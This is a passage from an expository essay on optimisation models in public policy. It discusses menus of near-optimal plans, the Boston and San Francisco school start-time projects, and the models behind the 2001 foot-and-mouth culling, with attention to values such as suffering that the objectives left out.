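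Li and Zhu acknowledge that their assumption may fail if there is a consistent, unknown bias for or against part of the range of plans. Their definitions allow for a known bias, because any expected effect of the unmodelled features belongs in Y. An analyst who suspects that cheap plans tend to be cruel could therefore lower Y for the cheapest plans. But if she uses cost alone as Y, the formula will underestimate the benefit of moving away from the optimum.

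### Asking people what the plans should differ in

Bergup and colleagues choose the variables by interviewing people before the search begins. They call their method value-focused MGA and tried it on the energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. The university used 209 GWh in 2019 and aims to eliminate its emissions by 2045.

They first interviewed 16 people, including university managers, students, staff, energy experts and a representative of a climate initiative. From the answers they drew up eleven measurable objectives. Some were financial, such as running costs and investment. Others included land use, exposure to energy prices, regulatory difficulty and the number of lorries needed to deliver fuel to the campus.

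For most of these objectives, the researchers identified one group of technologies that raises the measure the most and another that raises it the least. The optimiser then pushed the use of each group as high and as low as the slack allowed. It also pushed the use of one group up while pushing the other down. In the livestock example, vaccination would go in the low-suffering group, and slaughter and confinement would go in the high-suffering group. A search for the most vaccination within 10% slack would then find D.

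Five levels of slack, from 1% to 30%, produced 690 plans, some of them identical. Some came from an ordinary MGA search that varied one technology at a time. The cheapest plan brought the total to 691.

Twelve people gave their preferences in a second round of interviews. Two answered jointly, so the study counts eleven stakeholders. The interviewers used the swing method to weight the objectives. In its usual form, a person imagines a plan that does as badly as possible on every objective, says which objective she would improve first, and rates the other improvements against that one. For the most important objectives, the interviewers also asked what level would give half the value of a full improvement from worst to best.

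Finally, they presented hypothetical plans to find out whether a good result on one objective could make up for a bad result on another. Most people didn't accept full compensation, so the researchers combined the scores with a formula that penalises uneven plans:

V = (Σ w_j v_j^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.2.

Each v_j is the plan's value on one objective, from 0 to 1, and w_j is that objective's weight. With two equally weighted objectives, a plan with values of 1 and 0 would get 0.5 from a simple average but only 0.03 from this formula, while a plan with 0.5 on each objective would get 0.5 from both.

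The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder, and was in the top 10% for only three of the eleven. So by their stated preferences, every stakeholder favoured dozens of plans over the one a cost-minimising model would have recommended. But the cheapest plan still ranked above at least 490 others for everyone, partly because most stakeholders gave economic performance the most weight of the five broad categories.

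The exact ranks should be read with some caution. The list contained duplicates, and several plans had almost equal values for each stakeholder, so a large difference in rank could reflect a small difference in value. The ranks also come from a formula fitted to interview answers, not from people considering the cheapest plan and rejecting it. A person who favours a costlier plan in an interview might decide differently if her department had to pay for it.

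The evidence that the interviews improved the search itself is mixed. Searching by stakeholders' objectives produced a noticeably wider range of results for investment, staffing, technical difficulty and use of campus land than varying one technology at a time. For the other objectives, varying one technology at a time already covered nearly the whole range. However, the plans found by searching by stakeholders' objectives were more evenly spread between the extremes.

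Even this method left out the technical reliability of the energy supply. Several stakeholders said it was important, but the researchers had not modelled it explicitly, so they couldn't include it in the evaluation. The diversity of energy sources was one of the eleven objectives, but it depends on the whole mix of technologies, so the researchers could use it only to judge plans, not to guide the search.

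### A Pareto menu for pandemic policy

When people already agree on the main conflict, putting both sides of it into the model may seem simpler. *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024) does this for COVID-19 policy with a system called RHEA. Its menu trades off the predicted number of cases against the stringency of the measures used to prevent them.

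The plans came from an international competition in which 102 teams from 23 countries submitted programs for setting policy. Each program proposed a 90-day schedule for a given country or region. The schedule set a level from 0 to 4 for each of twelve kinds of measure, including school closures, limits on gatherings and face coverings. Meyerson and colleagues trained 169 neural networks, each to imitate one program. They then combined and altered the networks over 100 generations, keeping those that gave the best trade-offs between stringency and predicted cases.

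For about 75% of the Pareto front formed by the imitated programs, RHEA found a network whose policy had both fewer predicted cases and less stringency. Starting from expert submissions also worked much better than starting from random networks.

This menu lets a minister choose how much restriction to accept for fewer cases, and it includes policies that no single team proposed. But the cost figure counts all twelve kinds of measure equally. If one schedule closes schools and another closes workplaces at the same total stringency, only the one with fewer predicted cases stays on the front. A minister who cares particularly about schooling may never see the schedule she would prefer, for the same reason that the front for cost and duration left out plan D.

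RHEA also produced some schedules that changed the measures more often than any of the experts' schedules did. Meyerson and colleagues accept that frequent changes take effort to implement, although they point out that Portugal and France used weekly cycles for a time. Neither of the two objectives, predicted cases and stringency, includes this effort, so the optimiser did not penalise schedules that required more of it.

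Meyerson and colleagues estimate that decision makers would choose a RHEA policy almost every time. They took the stringency levels that governments had imposed and found which method offered the fewest predicted cases at each level. The estimate therefore assumes that a government with a given tolerance for restrictions cares only about the number of cases. They acknowledge that costs would need adjusting to each place and that they had not yet tested the system with users.

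A menu of near-optimal plans would suit this problem too. For a chosen level of stringency, an analyst could accept slightly more predicted cases and look for schedules that differ in what they close. The minister could then compare a plan that keeps schools open with one that keeps workplaces open, even if nobody had assigned a separate value to either.

### How long should the menu be?

Every method described here can produce more plans than anyone has time to read, which is why the police districting work stopped at five. Bergup and colleagues report that in earlier work on the Bochum campus, the people consulted found a large set of plans hard to interpret.

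Li and Zhu's formula suggests that a short menu loses less than one might expect. Suppose σ is 10 and the analyst can find any number of unrelated plans with the same score. A second plan adds 5.6 points to the expected value of the best, a third adds 2.8, a fourth 1.8 and a fifth 1.3. If reading each extra plan takes effort worth one point, the best menu has six plans, because the sixth adds 1.04 points and a seventh would add only 0.85. In practice the gains would shrink faster, because there are only so many good, unrelated plans within a limited slack.

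This calculation assumes that the chooser always picks the best plan on the menu. If a long list tires her and she settles for the first tolerable plan, an extra option can leave her worse off. The calculation also assumes that the plans differ in how they treat what the model leaves out. Five plans that all neglect the animals are no better for the minister than one, so looking further may be worth more than the formula suggests.

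One way to shorten a list of plans is to remove those that are clearly redundant. In van de Laar's example, a model recommends spending €10 million on renewable energy and €10 million on fossil fuels. Spending €15 million and €6 million instead would cost 5% more in total but might be easier to defend politically. He treats each kind of investment as a separate objective and counts a plan as relevant unless another plan spends less on all of them. The second plan is therefore kept, since it spends less on fossil fuels than the first, but a plan that spent €10.5 million on each would be removed because the first spends less on both.

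In tests on a simplified energy model, a method he designed around this criterion found more relevant plans than the traditional MGA methods did. It is less clear that people would find the same plans useful. The criterion works if spending less on each item is better, other things being equal. But a filter that treats transport, vets and pain relief as costs will discard a livestock plan that spends a little more than another on all three, even if the extra money would spare the animals a great deal of suffering.

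The Bochum study shortened its list of 691 plans by ranking them according to each stakeholder's preferences and examining the top 10% for each. This revealed some agreement that was not visible in the full list. The use of most technologies varied widely across the full list, but every stakeholder's top plans used deep geothermal heat to its full capacity, despite the high investment required. No plan was in everyone's top 10%, and stakeholders disagreed mainly about heat pumps and biomass.

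Ranking makes a long list manageable by applying a new objective. If that objective covers only what people mentioned in interviews, it can remove a plan whose advantage nobody mentioned. The Bochum ranking left out reliability, so a slightly lower-ranked plan with a much more reliable supply could have dropped out unnoticed. A designer can reduce this risk by keeping a few places on the final menu for plans that rank a little lower but differ from the favourites, much as the original search accepted somewhat worse scores to find plans unlike the optimum.

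## What happened when school districts used an optimiser to set school hours?

Many American school districts stagger their start times so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. Moving a school from 9:30 to 7:30 may therefore save money, but it also changes when families get up, go to work and need childcare. Boston and San Francisco each used an optimiser to choose new times, and the researchers Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin worked on both projects. Boston shelved its plan two weeks after the school committee approved it. San Francisco's new schedule took effect in August 2021.

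### What Boston asked the optimiser to do

Most of Boston's school start times dated from 1990. By 2017, 74% of high school students began before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that teenagers start no earlier than 8:30. The district also spent more than 10% of its $1 billion budget on transport.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, first describe a program for planning bus routes. With start times unchanged, it needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the district's manual routes. They then built a model for choosing the start times, which minimises

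Σ_α η_α Σ_{S,S′} c_α(S, t_S, S′, t_S′),

where t_S is the start time of school S. Each α is one of the district's objectives, c_α is the penalty that a pair of schools incurs under that objective, and η_α is the objective's weight. For bus costs, the penalty is lowest when a bus can finish a trip for one school and go straight on to a trip for the other. Other penalties depend on one school alone, such as a penalty for starting a high school before 8:00. The program picks a few schools at random, finds their best times while holding every other school fixed, and repeats this until it stops finding improvements. One schedule found in this way needed only 450 buses.

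Officials had to decide which objectives to include. In autumn 2016, the district asked parents and staff to rate start times at 15-minute intervals from 7:00 to 9:30. According to Metro's *parents upset with bps start time changes create petition*, 7,500 families and 2,200 teachers replied. The district gave parents' ratings twice the weight of staff ratings and averaged them into a score to measure how well any schedule matched people's preferences.

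The score was hard to use because parents at the same school disagreed so much that any start time would have had supporters and critics. Raising satisfaction by one point could also require dozens more buses. The district therefore looked for shared goals, and its consultations produced four: have more high school students start after 8:00, have fewer elementary pupils finish after 4:00 p.m., give priority to schools with high special education needs, and put transport savings into classrooms. The district also wanted to achieve these goals equitably.

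Dropping the score solved a problem, because an average of conflicting wishes may please nobody. But it also meant that, for most schools, the optimiser no longer accounted for how families felt about their own hours.

The optimiser could have taken the size of each change into account. Bertsimas and colleagues list limiting change among the objectives they explored with the district, and their model allows the penalty to take any form. If the penalty were the number of minutes by which a school's start time moved, moving one school by two hours would be as bad as moving four schools by 30 minutes each. If the penalty were the square of that number, moving the one school would be four times as bad (14,400 against 3,600). However, limiting change was not one of the four main goals because of a decision about priorities.

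The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district. The plan officials chose appears in the paper under the label "Optimal".

### The plan and the objections

In December 2017, the Boston School Committee voted unanimously that future start times should optimise the agreed criteria. According to the Boston Teachers Union, the district published the list of new times the following evening. So the committee endorsed the criteria before families could see from the published list what they meant for their own school.

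The plan did well by its own criteria. It would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 p.m. from 33% to 15%. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later account of the project, puts the saving at $12 million a year. But the plan would have changed the start times of 85% of schools, with a median change of one hour. At 17 schools, mostly for younger children, the day would have begun at least two hours earlier, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*. Some elementary schools were due to start at 7:15 and finish at 1:15.

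More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the changes to school hours. While the plan was under review, Bertsimas and colleagues wrote that it had been delayed so its weights and constraints could be adjusted, but the district never carried out the plan.

The clearest objections concerned work and childcare, which were not among the optimiser's goals. Parents told Metro, in *bps to reconsider new school start times after parent backlash*, that early finishes would mean paying more for after-school care. A city councillor worried about single-income families who could not afford it. The Boston Globe, quoted in Slashdot's *MIT's Elegant Schoolbus Algorithm Was No Match For Angry Parents*, reported that hundreds of families faced a change in start times from 9:30 to 7:15, and that some parents would have had to rearrange their work or leave their jobs. Boston's optimiser could reduce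 the cost of buses by raising costs for families, which it did not count, much as the livestock optimiser cut spending on care to pay for tracing.

Other parents objected to how the plan distributed its burdens. Many supported later hours for high schools but couldn't see why their own children's schools should change so much. Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the research with Delarue and Martin, told K-12 Dive that it is hard to see the big picture when the effect on your own children is bad. Self-interest may explain some of the anger, but a parent could also think it unfair for a few schools to bear so much of the burden for the benefit of others.

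The old schedule was unfair too. Elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Response rates to the district's survey were also lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. If the petition had the same gap in responses, it would have over-represented families who were doing well under the old hours. We can't tell from the number of signatures, because it doesn't show who signed.

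Dislike of change is harder to isolate. A family might have to rearrange a job only once, while a 1:15 finish means paying for childcare every year. One way to separate dislike of change from dislike of the hours themselves is to ask families who already have an early start whether they like it. At Boston Renaissance, an elementary school that started at 7:30, only 17% of parents named 7:30 as their favourite time. That is almost twice an even share among the eleven options, so habit may have made the early start more acceptable to some parents, but most would still have preferred another time.

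Some critics distrusted how the district had reached its decision. The petition asked for changes based on "community input and not an MIT algorithm", as Boston Magazine reported in *City Councilors Criticize Changes to Boston Public School Start Times*. The district had spent 18 months on consultation and held 17 meetings. But according to the Globe, officials had asked people which times they preferred without presenting them with changes as dramatic as those in the plan. A parent's low rating for 7:15 doesn't show whether she would accept a move from 9:30 to 7:15 so that high school students can sleep longer.

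These reasons can overlap, as in the case of the Henderson, a school that teaches children with and without disabilities together. One critic told the Dorchester Reporter that the school's much earlier start looked like a decision made on autopilot, and asked whether anyone had considered taking the school out of the plan. Special education was one of the district's four goals, so the objective did not leave it out entirely, but it may have had too little weight, or the measure may have missed what mattered at this school. The critic may also have wanted a person to consider the case whatever the optimiser recommended.

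Officials could compare many schedules, but families were reacting to only one. If families stopped it, the old schedule would remain, with its early high school starts. Many would probably have preferred a plan with later high school hours and no two-hour shifts. Bertsimas and colleagues write that the same model could include the families' concerns as objectives, so a better compromise plausibly existed, though perhaps with a smaller saving.

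### How San Francisco's officials chose

San Francisco's chief of school operations contacted Delarue in December 2020. A new California law required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30 by summer 2022. The city's schools had used up to 19 start times before the pandemic. Teaching was now largely online, and the district wanted new hours ready for the return to classrooms.

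In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026) present the method they developed with the district. They start from a difficulty that Lian calls a chicken-and-egg dilemma in an earlier abstract. Policymakers understand the objectives and constraints but can't solve the optimisation problem, and the researchers who can solve it don't know enough about the policy.

The researchers first made the optimiser faster by using a much simpler approximation of transport costs than in Boston, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches. Given a set of priorities, the new program produced a schedule in tens of seconds instead of 30 minutes. Its estimates of bus costs were less precise, but Delarue says the aim was to find schedules that were "good enough" and wouldn't exceed the transport budget.

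The researchers then used the program to reduce more than a septillion possible schedules to a few thousand reasonable ones, which were near-optimal and differed from one another, much like the menus that MGA produces. That was still far too many to read, so the researchers built tools to search them. Officials ticked boxes in a Google spreadsheet to impose constraints and received the best schedules that satisfied them. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, users could see how each choice affected transport costs, community preferences and disruption to existing routines.

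This let officials act on concerns they had not mentioned at the start. If an official disliked something about a schedule, she could add a constraint and look again, without explaining the problem to a researcher and waiting for new results. She could also see what she would have to give up to get the change she wanted. Families in Boston could object to a two-hour change, but they had no comparable way to see what it would take to avoid one.

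Delarue and colleagues support this approach with a mathematical model of two teams that depend on each other's progress. In the model, reducing that dependence matters more than making either team faster. Suppose officials need 30 rounds of questions before they settle on a schedule, and each round waits a week for a meeting with the researchers. Halving the computing time from 30 minutes to 15 would save 7.5 hours over 30 weeks. If officials could run the searches themselves, they might finish in days. They would still need a fairly fast optimiser, because few people will explore many alternatives if each takes half an hour.

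The schedule they chose gives some idea of what officials asked for. It used only three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, which left enough time for one bus to serve three schools. Older students started later, as the law required. Many elementary schools near each other finished at the same time so that their teachers could attend professional development together, a goal that a model optimising only buses would not take into account.

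Officials had settled on the new times by April 2021, and the school district announced them on 25 May (SFUSD, 2021). Of the 127 schools counted in the announcement, 48 kept their start times and 15 changed theirs by an hour or more. The median change was between 15 and 30 minutes across all the schools, and between 40 and 50 minutes among those that changed. In Boston, the median change would have been an hour.

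Delarue and colleagues report that the project updated the schedules of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year in transport costs, compared with the district's forecast of about $3 million. Three schools did not move to their new start time until autumn 2022. Delarue and colleagues describe the project as the first optimisation-driven change to school start times in the United States.

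Accounts differ on who took part in San Francisco's search. UVA Darden and INFORMS describe policymakers and district leaders using the tools. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) also includes principals and parents, and attributes Boston's failure to people feeling excluded. If only officials took part in San Francisco, most families there learned about a schedule that somebody else had chosen, much as families in Boston did. The change also drew public scrutiny. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Youth, Young Adult, and Families Committee Meeting Minutes* (2021) list a June hearing on the reasons for the decision.

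Drossman and colleagues also tested whether going back and forth helps an optimiser find what someone wants. They took ten San Francisco schools and the three start times, which gives 59,049 possible schedules. Language models played principals, parents and officials, each with a hidden formula for scoring schedules. Another language model, equipped with optimisation tools, proposed schedules to them. Over almost 3,500 conversations, the simulated people got their best possible schedule 65% of the time, compared with 17% after a single exchange. The single exchange did badly even when the simulated person tried to give all the relevant information at once.

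This supports the idea that people should see proposals before finalising their requirements. But each simulated person had definite preferences from the start and chose alone, so the experiment could not test whether real officials discover new concerns as they search, or whether a city will accept the schedule they choose.

### What families thought afterwards

In spring 2022, the district invited only families and staff at elementary and K–8 schools to take a voluntary survey about the new hours (SFUSD, 2022), so it left out families whose children were all in high school, the age group with the most to gain from later starts.

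Shrey Patel analysed the responses in a research poster, *Surprise?*, and found a mean satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. The average excludes 531 blank answers out of 6,304 responses. It hides a large difference between people who got the start time they wanted and people who didn't:

| Start time received | Mean satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
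| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

If everyone who rated the new hours also ranked the three times, these figures imply that between about 39% and 63% of them got their first choice. The average rating would rise or fall with that share, regardless of how officials chose the schedule. It mostly measures how people felt about their own hours, and someone happy with 8:40 may still have thought the district consulted too little.

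Average satisfaction also varied by race: it was 3.41 among Asian respondents, 3.24 among white respondents and 2.98 among African American respondents. An analysis that adjusted for differences between schools found that satisfaction fell by 0.031 points for each minute a start time moved later, or about 1.5 points for a 50-minute move. This estimate should be treated with caution because all the families at a school normally have the same change in hours, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the change from the school's other features. Still, it suggests that later starts can be unpopular with younger children's families, as much earlier starts were in Boston.

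Response rates were below 10% at one group of schools and ranged from 10% to almost 50% at the rest. Respondents at schools with higher response rates tended to be slightly less satisfied. Patel reweighted the results to match the district's population by race, school and other characteristics, and the average rose by no more than 0.04. This suggests that the mix of groups in the sample had little effect on the average. But reweighting can't correct the result if people who answered felt differently from those in the same group who didn't.

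Delarue and colleagues describe a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, more than four times the number of responses on Patel's poster. If 27,000 is the number invited, about 23% replied, which would be consistent with the rates at individual schools. Alternatively, the poster may cover only part of the data. INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes, but a mean of 3.26 doesn't establish that by itself, because many people could have answered "neutral".

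### What else differed between the two cities

The different outcomes fit the researchers' view that officials need to explore alternatives themselves. But San Francisco also had advantages unrelated to its spreadsheet.

The most important difference was probably the law. Boston's families could keep the old schedule if they defeated the new one, but San Francisco would have had to change the hours of its non-compliant middle and high schools by July 2022 anyway, so an opponent there had to argue for a different change. The pandemic had also interrupted routines. Most schools had already changed their hours for distance learning and again when pupils returned to the classroom, and the new times took effect as the district fully reopened. Parents who had not taken a child to school at the old time for over a year may have had less to rearrange.

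San Francisco's choice of start times also ruled out the most extreme changes. Its schools had started between 7:40 and 9:30, and every school now had to start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, so no school could move earlier by more than 1 hour 40 minutes, and none could start at 7:15. Boston might have avoided some of the anger with a similar limit, even if its officials had used the optimiser in the same way.

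On the day the district announced the new hours, KTVU's *State officials withhold funds from SFUSD for noncompliance* (2021) described parents' anger at San Francisco's slow return to in-person teaching. That anger could have made families less willing to trust another decision, or it could have drawn attention away from the timetable.

Delarue and Martin also knew what had gone wrong in Boston when they came to San Francisco, so they might have done better there with any tool. They helped design the system whose success they report, so they know in detail how it worked but also have a stake in the result. Outsiders can check the saving and the published timetable fairly easily. It is harder to check whether the schedule survived because of the interactive tools, since no comparable district faced the same law and reopening with only a single recommended plan.

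## When a policy model left out suffering, was that why people objected?

Boston's families objected before the new school hours took effect, and the district dropped the plan. In 2001, the British government went ahead with a plan that was at least as unpopular. To stop an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease, it ordered the slaughter of livestock on thousands of farms where nobody had reported the disease. Epidemic models supported the policy.

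The government made the choice, and it accepted the plan. The farmers who lost their animals were never offered proposals to choose from, so their protests can't show how people respond when they are. The protests may still show what people thought the models had left out.

### What the models counted

Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, sheep, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. An outbreak usually leads other countries to ban imports of livestock products. *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009) reports that the 2001 epidemic lasted seven months and reached 2,026 farms. Officials also culled animals on 8,570 other farms as a precaution. The most controversial part of this programme was the contiguous cull, which began on 27 March and targeted farms that shared a boundary with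 an infected one.

The models used in this debate simulate how the disease would spread under a policy that somebody has specified. They usually compare a handful of policies, whereas an optimiser might search through millions of plans. Tildesley and colleagues adapted a model that dates from the epidemic itself. In it, the rate at which an infected farm i infects another farm j is

(Σ_s S_s N_{s,j}^{p_s}) × (Σ_s T_s N_{s,i}^{q_s}) × K(d_ij).

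N is the number of animals of species s on a farm, S is how easily that species catches the disease, and T is how readily it passes it on. The powers p and q allow the risk to grow out of proportion to herd size. K depends on the distance d between the two farms and is largest when they are close.

This is why the neighbours of an infected farm were an obvious target. Some would already have the disease without showing signs. Slaughtering the healthy herds also slows the epidemic by leaving fewer farms nearby for the virus to infect.

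Whether that is worthwhile depends on the objective. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, a later modelling paper, describes the primary aim in 2001 as minimising the number of farms or livestock lost, whether on infected farms or through precautionary culling. The objective therefore counted slaughter as a loss, and killing healthy herds was worthwhile only where it would save a larger number of others.

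Tildesley and colleagues used the same kind of count to judge the policy in retrospect. They simulated the epidemic many times under different rules, keeping the delays that occurred in 2001:

| Policy towards neighbouring farms | Farms losing livestock (average) | Length of epidemic (days) |
|---|---|---|
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 | 346 |
| Cull some, choosing those at lowest risk | 11,405 | 234 |
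| Cull some, choosing at random | 10,413 | 208 |
| Cull all | 9,223 | 195 |
| Cull every farm within 0.8 km instead | 11,125 | 137 |

In the real epidemic, 10,598 farms lost livestock over 220 days. The simulations therefore suggest that the contiguous cull saved farms overall, even though officials carried it out imperfectly. The result also depends on where an outbreak starts. In Devon, which has a lot of livestock, culling on neighbouring farms reduced the average loss from 1,029 farms to 469, but in Surrey, which has much less, it raised the loss from 30 to 32.

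A count of farms gives a farm with 20 sheep the same weight as one with 500 cattle, and it ignores whether the animals were healthy, how they died and what their deaths did to the family that kept them. The analysis also excludes about 2.3 million animals for which welfare was the stated reason for slaughter (1.8 million sheep, 306,000 pigs and 166,000 cattle), because that slaughter was not aimed at farms with a higher risk of infection. This exclusion is reasonable in a study of how disease spreads.

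Counting suffering might not have helped the critics' case. If most of it came from the slaughter, or from restrictions that lasted as long as the epidemic, then culling all the neighbouring farms would have reduced it, because that policy lost 3,922 fewer farms than leaving them alone and ended the epidemic 151 days sooner. As with early vaccination in the livestock example, minimising the loss included in the objective can also reduce suffering that was left out.

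The choice between culling all neighbours and culling everything within 0.8 km is less clear. The wider cull would have ended the epidemic 58 days earlier, but with the loss of 1,902 more farms. Tildesley and colleagues leave that trade-off to policymakers. A minister who also cared about suffering would need to know how much of it came from the killing and how much from waiting for the epidemic to end.

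The two aims could also conflict over speed. Officials aimed to cull an infected farm within 24 hours of a report and the associated precautionary farms within 48, but rarely managed it. If they had met those targets while culling all neighbours, the average loss would have fallen from 9,223 farms to 7,468. If hurried teams handle animals more roughly, a model that counts only farms will still rank faster culling as better.

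### What people objected to

The best evidence that animals' suffering mattered to the public is in *Decision-making for foot-and-mouth disease control* (Probert, Shea and colleagues, 2016), which reports that public feedback and concern for animal welfare after 2001 led to more serious discussion of vaccination as an alternative. This describes the debate in general, and "animal welfare" could refer to pain, fear during handling or a belief that killing healthy animals is wrong. Tildesley and colleagues record that the contiguous cull was controversial, but not who opposed it or why.

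A farmer could have objected over a fact the model left out, by saying that her herd posed no risk, or over a value it left out, by calling the slaughter cruel.

There were many reasons to doubt the models' accuracy. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) draws on interviews with 24 scientists, policymakers and other users of models, as well as official documents and scientific papers. It describes modelling's role in 2001 as central and controversial. For example, databases gave each farm a single location, although some farms consist of separate pieces of land. Tildesley and colleagues had to estimate which farms were neighbours by dividing up the map around the farmhouses. During the cull itself, officials used maps and local knowledge to decide which farms shared a boundary, so this error affects the later defence of the policy more than the choice of which farms to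 cull.

Christley and colleagues also found that claims about the models varied with the audience. One scientific paper claimed that a model of the 2001 outbreak could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. A government report the following year, which shared an author with the paper, described predictions for individual farms as too uncertain to be of much use. The difference would have mattered a great deal to a farmer whose herd was at stake. A model can be useful for estimating how many farms a policy will save even if it can't reliably predict whether a particular herd is infected.

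The timing of the epidemic gave critics another argument. Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, date the peak in new cases to 21 March, six days before the national contiguous cull began, so the cull can't have caused the peak. But it may have shortened the rest of the epidemic, since new cases continued at an average of three a day over the last 140 days. Shanafelt and colleagues think that the cull and the earlier bans on moving livestock probably helped to slow the epidemic.

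Tildesley and colleagues defend the policy but concede a lot to its critics. Officials tended to choose small sheep farms for precautionary culling, although cattle farms were at greater risk. Tildesley and colleagues estimate that this poor targeting led to the loss of between 1,000 and 2,000 extra farms and prolonged the epidemic by up to a month. They also cite research suggesting that the disease may have been present on as little as a few per cent of the farms culled as a precaution, so a farmer on one of those farms who insisted that her animals were healthy was probably right.

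That doesn't show that the policy was wrong by its own standard, because removing healthy herds was part of how it worked. An inaccurate forecast wouldn't be enough to show it either. *Managing multiple sources of uncertainty*, a conference abstract using data from 2001, reports that early outbreak information can rank control measures correctly while giving a poor estimate of the final outcome.

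"My animals are healthy" can also be a moral objection. A farmer may accept that killing her herd would protect others and still think it worse to kill a healthy herd than to lose an infected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one policy loses 4,000 infected farms and no healthy ones, while another loses 1,000 infected farms and 2,500 healthy ones. The second policy loses fewer farms in total, 3,500 rather than 4,000. But the first is better if each healthy farm counts for more than 1.2 infected ones. At 1.5, for example, the second policy's loss is equivalent to 4,750 infected farms.

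The farmer's reason for that extra weight might be the distress of slaughter, or it might be fairness, because her herd would die to benefit other people's herds. Either reason would be a value the model left out, but only the first is about suffering.

The government's concessions also indicate which objections carried weight. From 26 April, it allowed exemptions for some cattle and rare breeds. It also let veterinary inspectors spare part of a holding if they thought that not all of it had been exposed to infection. The inspectors' power deals with a fact that a general rule would miss. The exemption for rare breeds protects something that a count of farms leaves out, like the breed that only plan E would save in the livestock example. Neither concession was specifically about suffering.

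Some people plausibly objected because of the suffering, but this evidence does not separate that reason from the others. People could object to the cull because they doubted the models, thought it was unfair, were losing their livelihoods or couldn't bear the killing, and many farmers probably had several of these reasons.

### Does the objective change the recommendation?

Leaving out suffering would have made little practical difference if the models would have recommended the same policy under any reasonable objective. Probert and colleagues tested how much the objective matters, using a hypothetical outbreak in Cumbria, the area worst affected in 2001. Teams ran five independently developed models of the disease on 7,837 simulated farms, ten of them infected at the start. They compared seven control measures, generally running each 100 times. Every measure included slaughter on infected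 farms, and one model could not simulate culling a whole zone.

The researchers measured success by the cost of compensation and vaccine, the length of the outbreak, and the number of animals culled. They summarised each measure in five ways, including the median, the variance and the chance of exceeding a threshold, which gave 15 possible objectives.

The table gives the median cost of each measure in one of the five models, which the paper calls model D.

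| Control measure | Median cost (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Vaccinate cattle within 3 km and let them live | 2.96 |
| Vaccinate cattle within 10 km and let them live | 2.97 |
| Cull infected farms only | 4.68 |
| Cull all farms within 3 km | 5.47 |
| Cull infected farms and their traced contacts | 6.06 |
| Vaccinate cattle within 3 km, then slaughter them | 28.85 |
| Vaccinate cattle within 10 km, then slaughter them | 125.51 |

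The ranking of the options changed with the objective. Culling everything within 3 km did very well on median outbreak length in three of the four models that could simulate it, but poorly on median cost and the number of animals killed. Vaccinating within 10 km and then slaughtering the cattle was the most expensive option in the table, but it performed well on length. *Quantifying the Value of Perfect Information in Emergency Vaccination Campaigns* similarly reports that minimising the length of an epidemic tends to favour severe culling, while minimising the number of animals culled may favour mass vaccination.

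Which policy looked best also depended on how the results were summarised. Culling only infected farms had a low median cost, but in most of the models it carried a higher risk of a very large outbreak. A minister might choose it to get the best typical result, but would not if their main concern was avoiding a disaster.

Animal welfare was not among the 15 objectives. The number of animals culled comes closest, but Probert and colleagues treat it as an important logistical constraint and write that reducing it is not generally a fundamental aim of controlling the disease. They also mention the emotional toll on farmers in a culling area as a possible source of conflict, but none of their objectives measures it.

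The study measured the length of an outbreak from the first reported cases until no infected animals remained. That length is the same whether the vaccinated cattle are later slaughtered or allowed to live, so an official who wanted only the shortest outbreak would have no reason to prefer the policy that spared them. Counting the wait for export markets to reopen would separate the two policies, but only by their effect on trade.

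Counting deaths would fix that case, but it is still a poor measure of suffering. In the livestock example, minimising the number of animals killed would mean choosing plan E, with its crowded sheds, over plan D, which causes far less suffering.

A French study tried to include the public's reaction directly. Marsot, Rautureau and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Stakeholders Influence, Geographic Level and Risk Perception on Strategic Decisions*, observe that mass slaughter can provoke public opposition but that models of the disease rarely take this into account. They simulated seven strategies across France and scored each simulated epidemic as

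Y = w_g X_g + w_p X_p + w_a X_a.

The three terms stand for the government, public opinion and the food industry, and each w is that group's influence. The loss is public spending for the government, the number of herds slaughtered for public opinion, and lost exports for the food industry. Each X is the proportional change in that loss from its average under the basic policy of slaughtering only herds with reported outbreaks, so a result that halves the loss scores −0.5.

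When the decision covered the whole country, a strategy based on vaccination came out best whatever the weights. That would have pleased people who opposed mass slaughter, but the study assumed, without asking them, that they cared about the number of herds. The model would therefore represent pain, grief and waste by the same number.

It is also nearly the same number that Tildesley and colleagues used to defend the contiguous cull. The two studies point to different policies partly because they compare different options. The main simulations of 2001 did not include vaccination, which the government had considered but never used. Tildesley and colleagues accept that well-targeted vaccination, combined with slaughter on infected farms and their traced contacts, would minimise the number of farms lost. Adding a cull of neighbouring farms would then tend to increase that number. A better set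 of options might therefore have satisfied someone who hated the killing of healthy herds in 2001, even with the same objective.

### What people say they would trade

After an epidemic, it is hard to tell which of several reasons led people to object. Surveys can isolate one reason by asking people to choose between outcomes that differ in known ways. The COVID-19 pandemic prompted several such surveys, partly because restrictions that reduced infections could also cause distress. RHEA's pandemic menus left out this distress.

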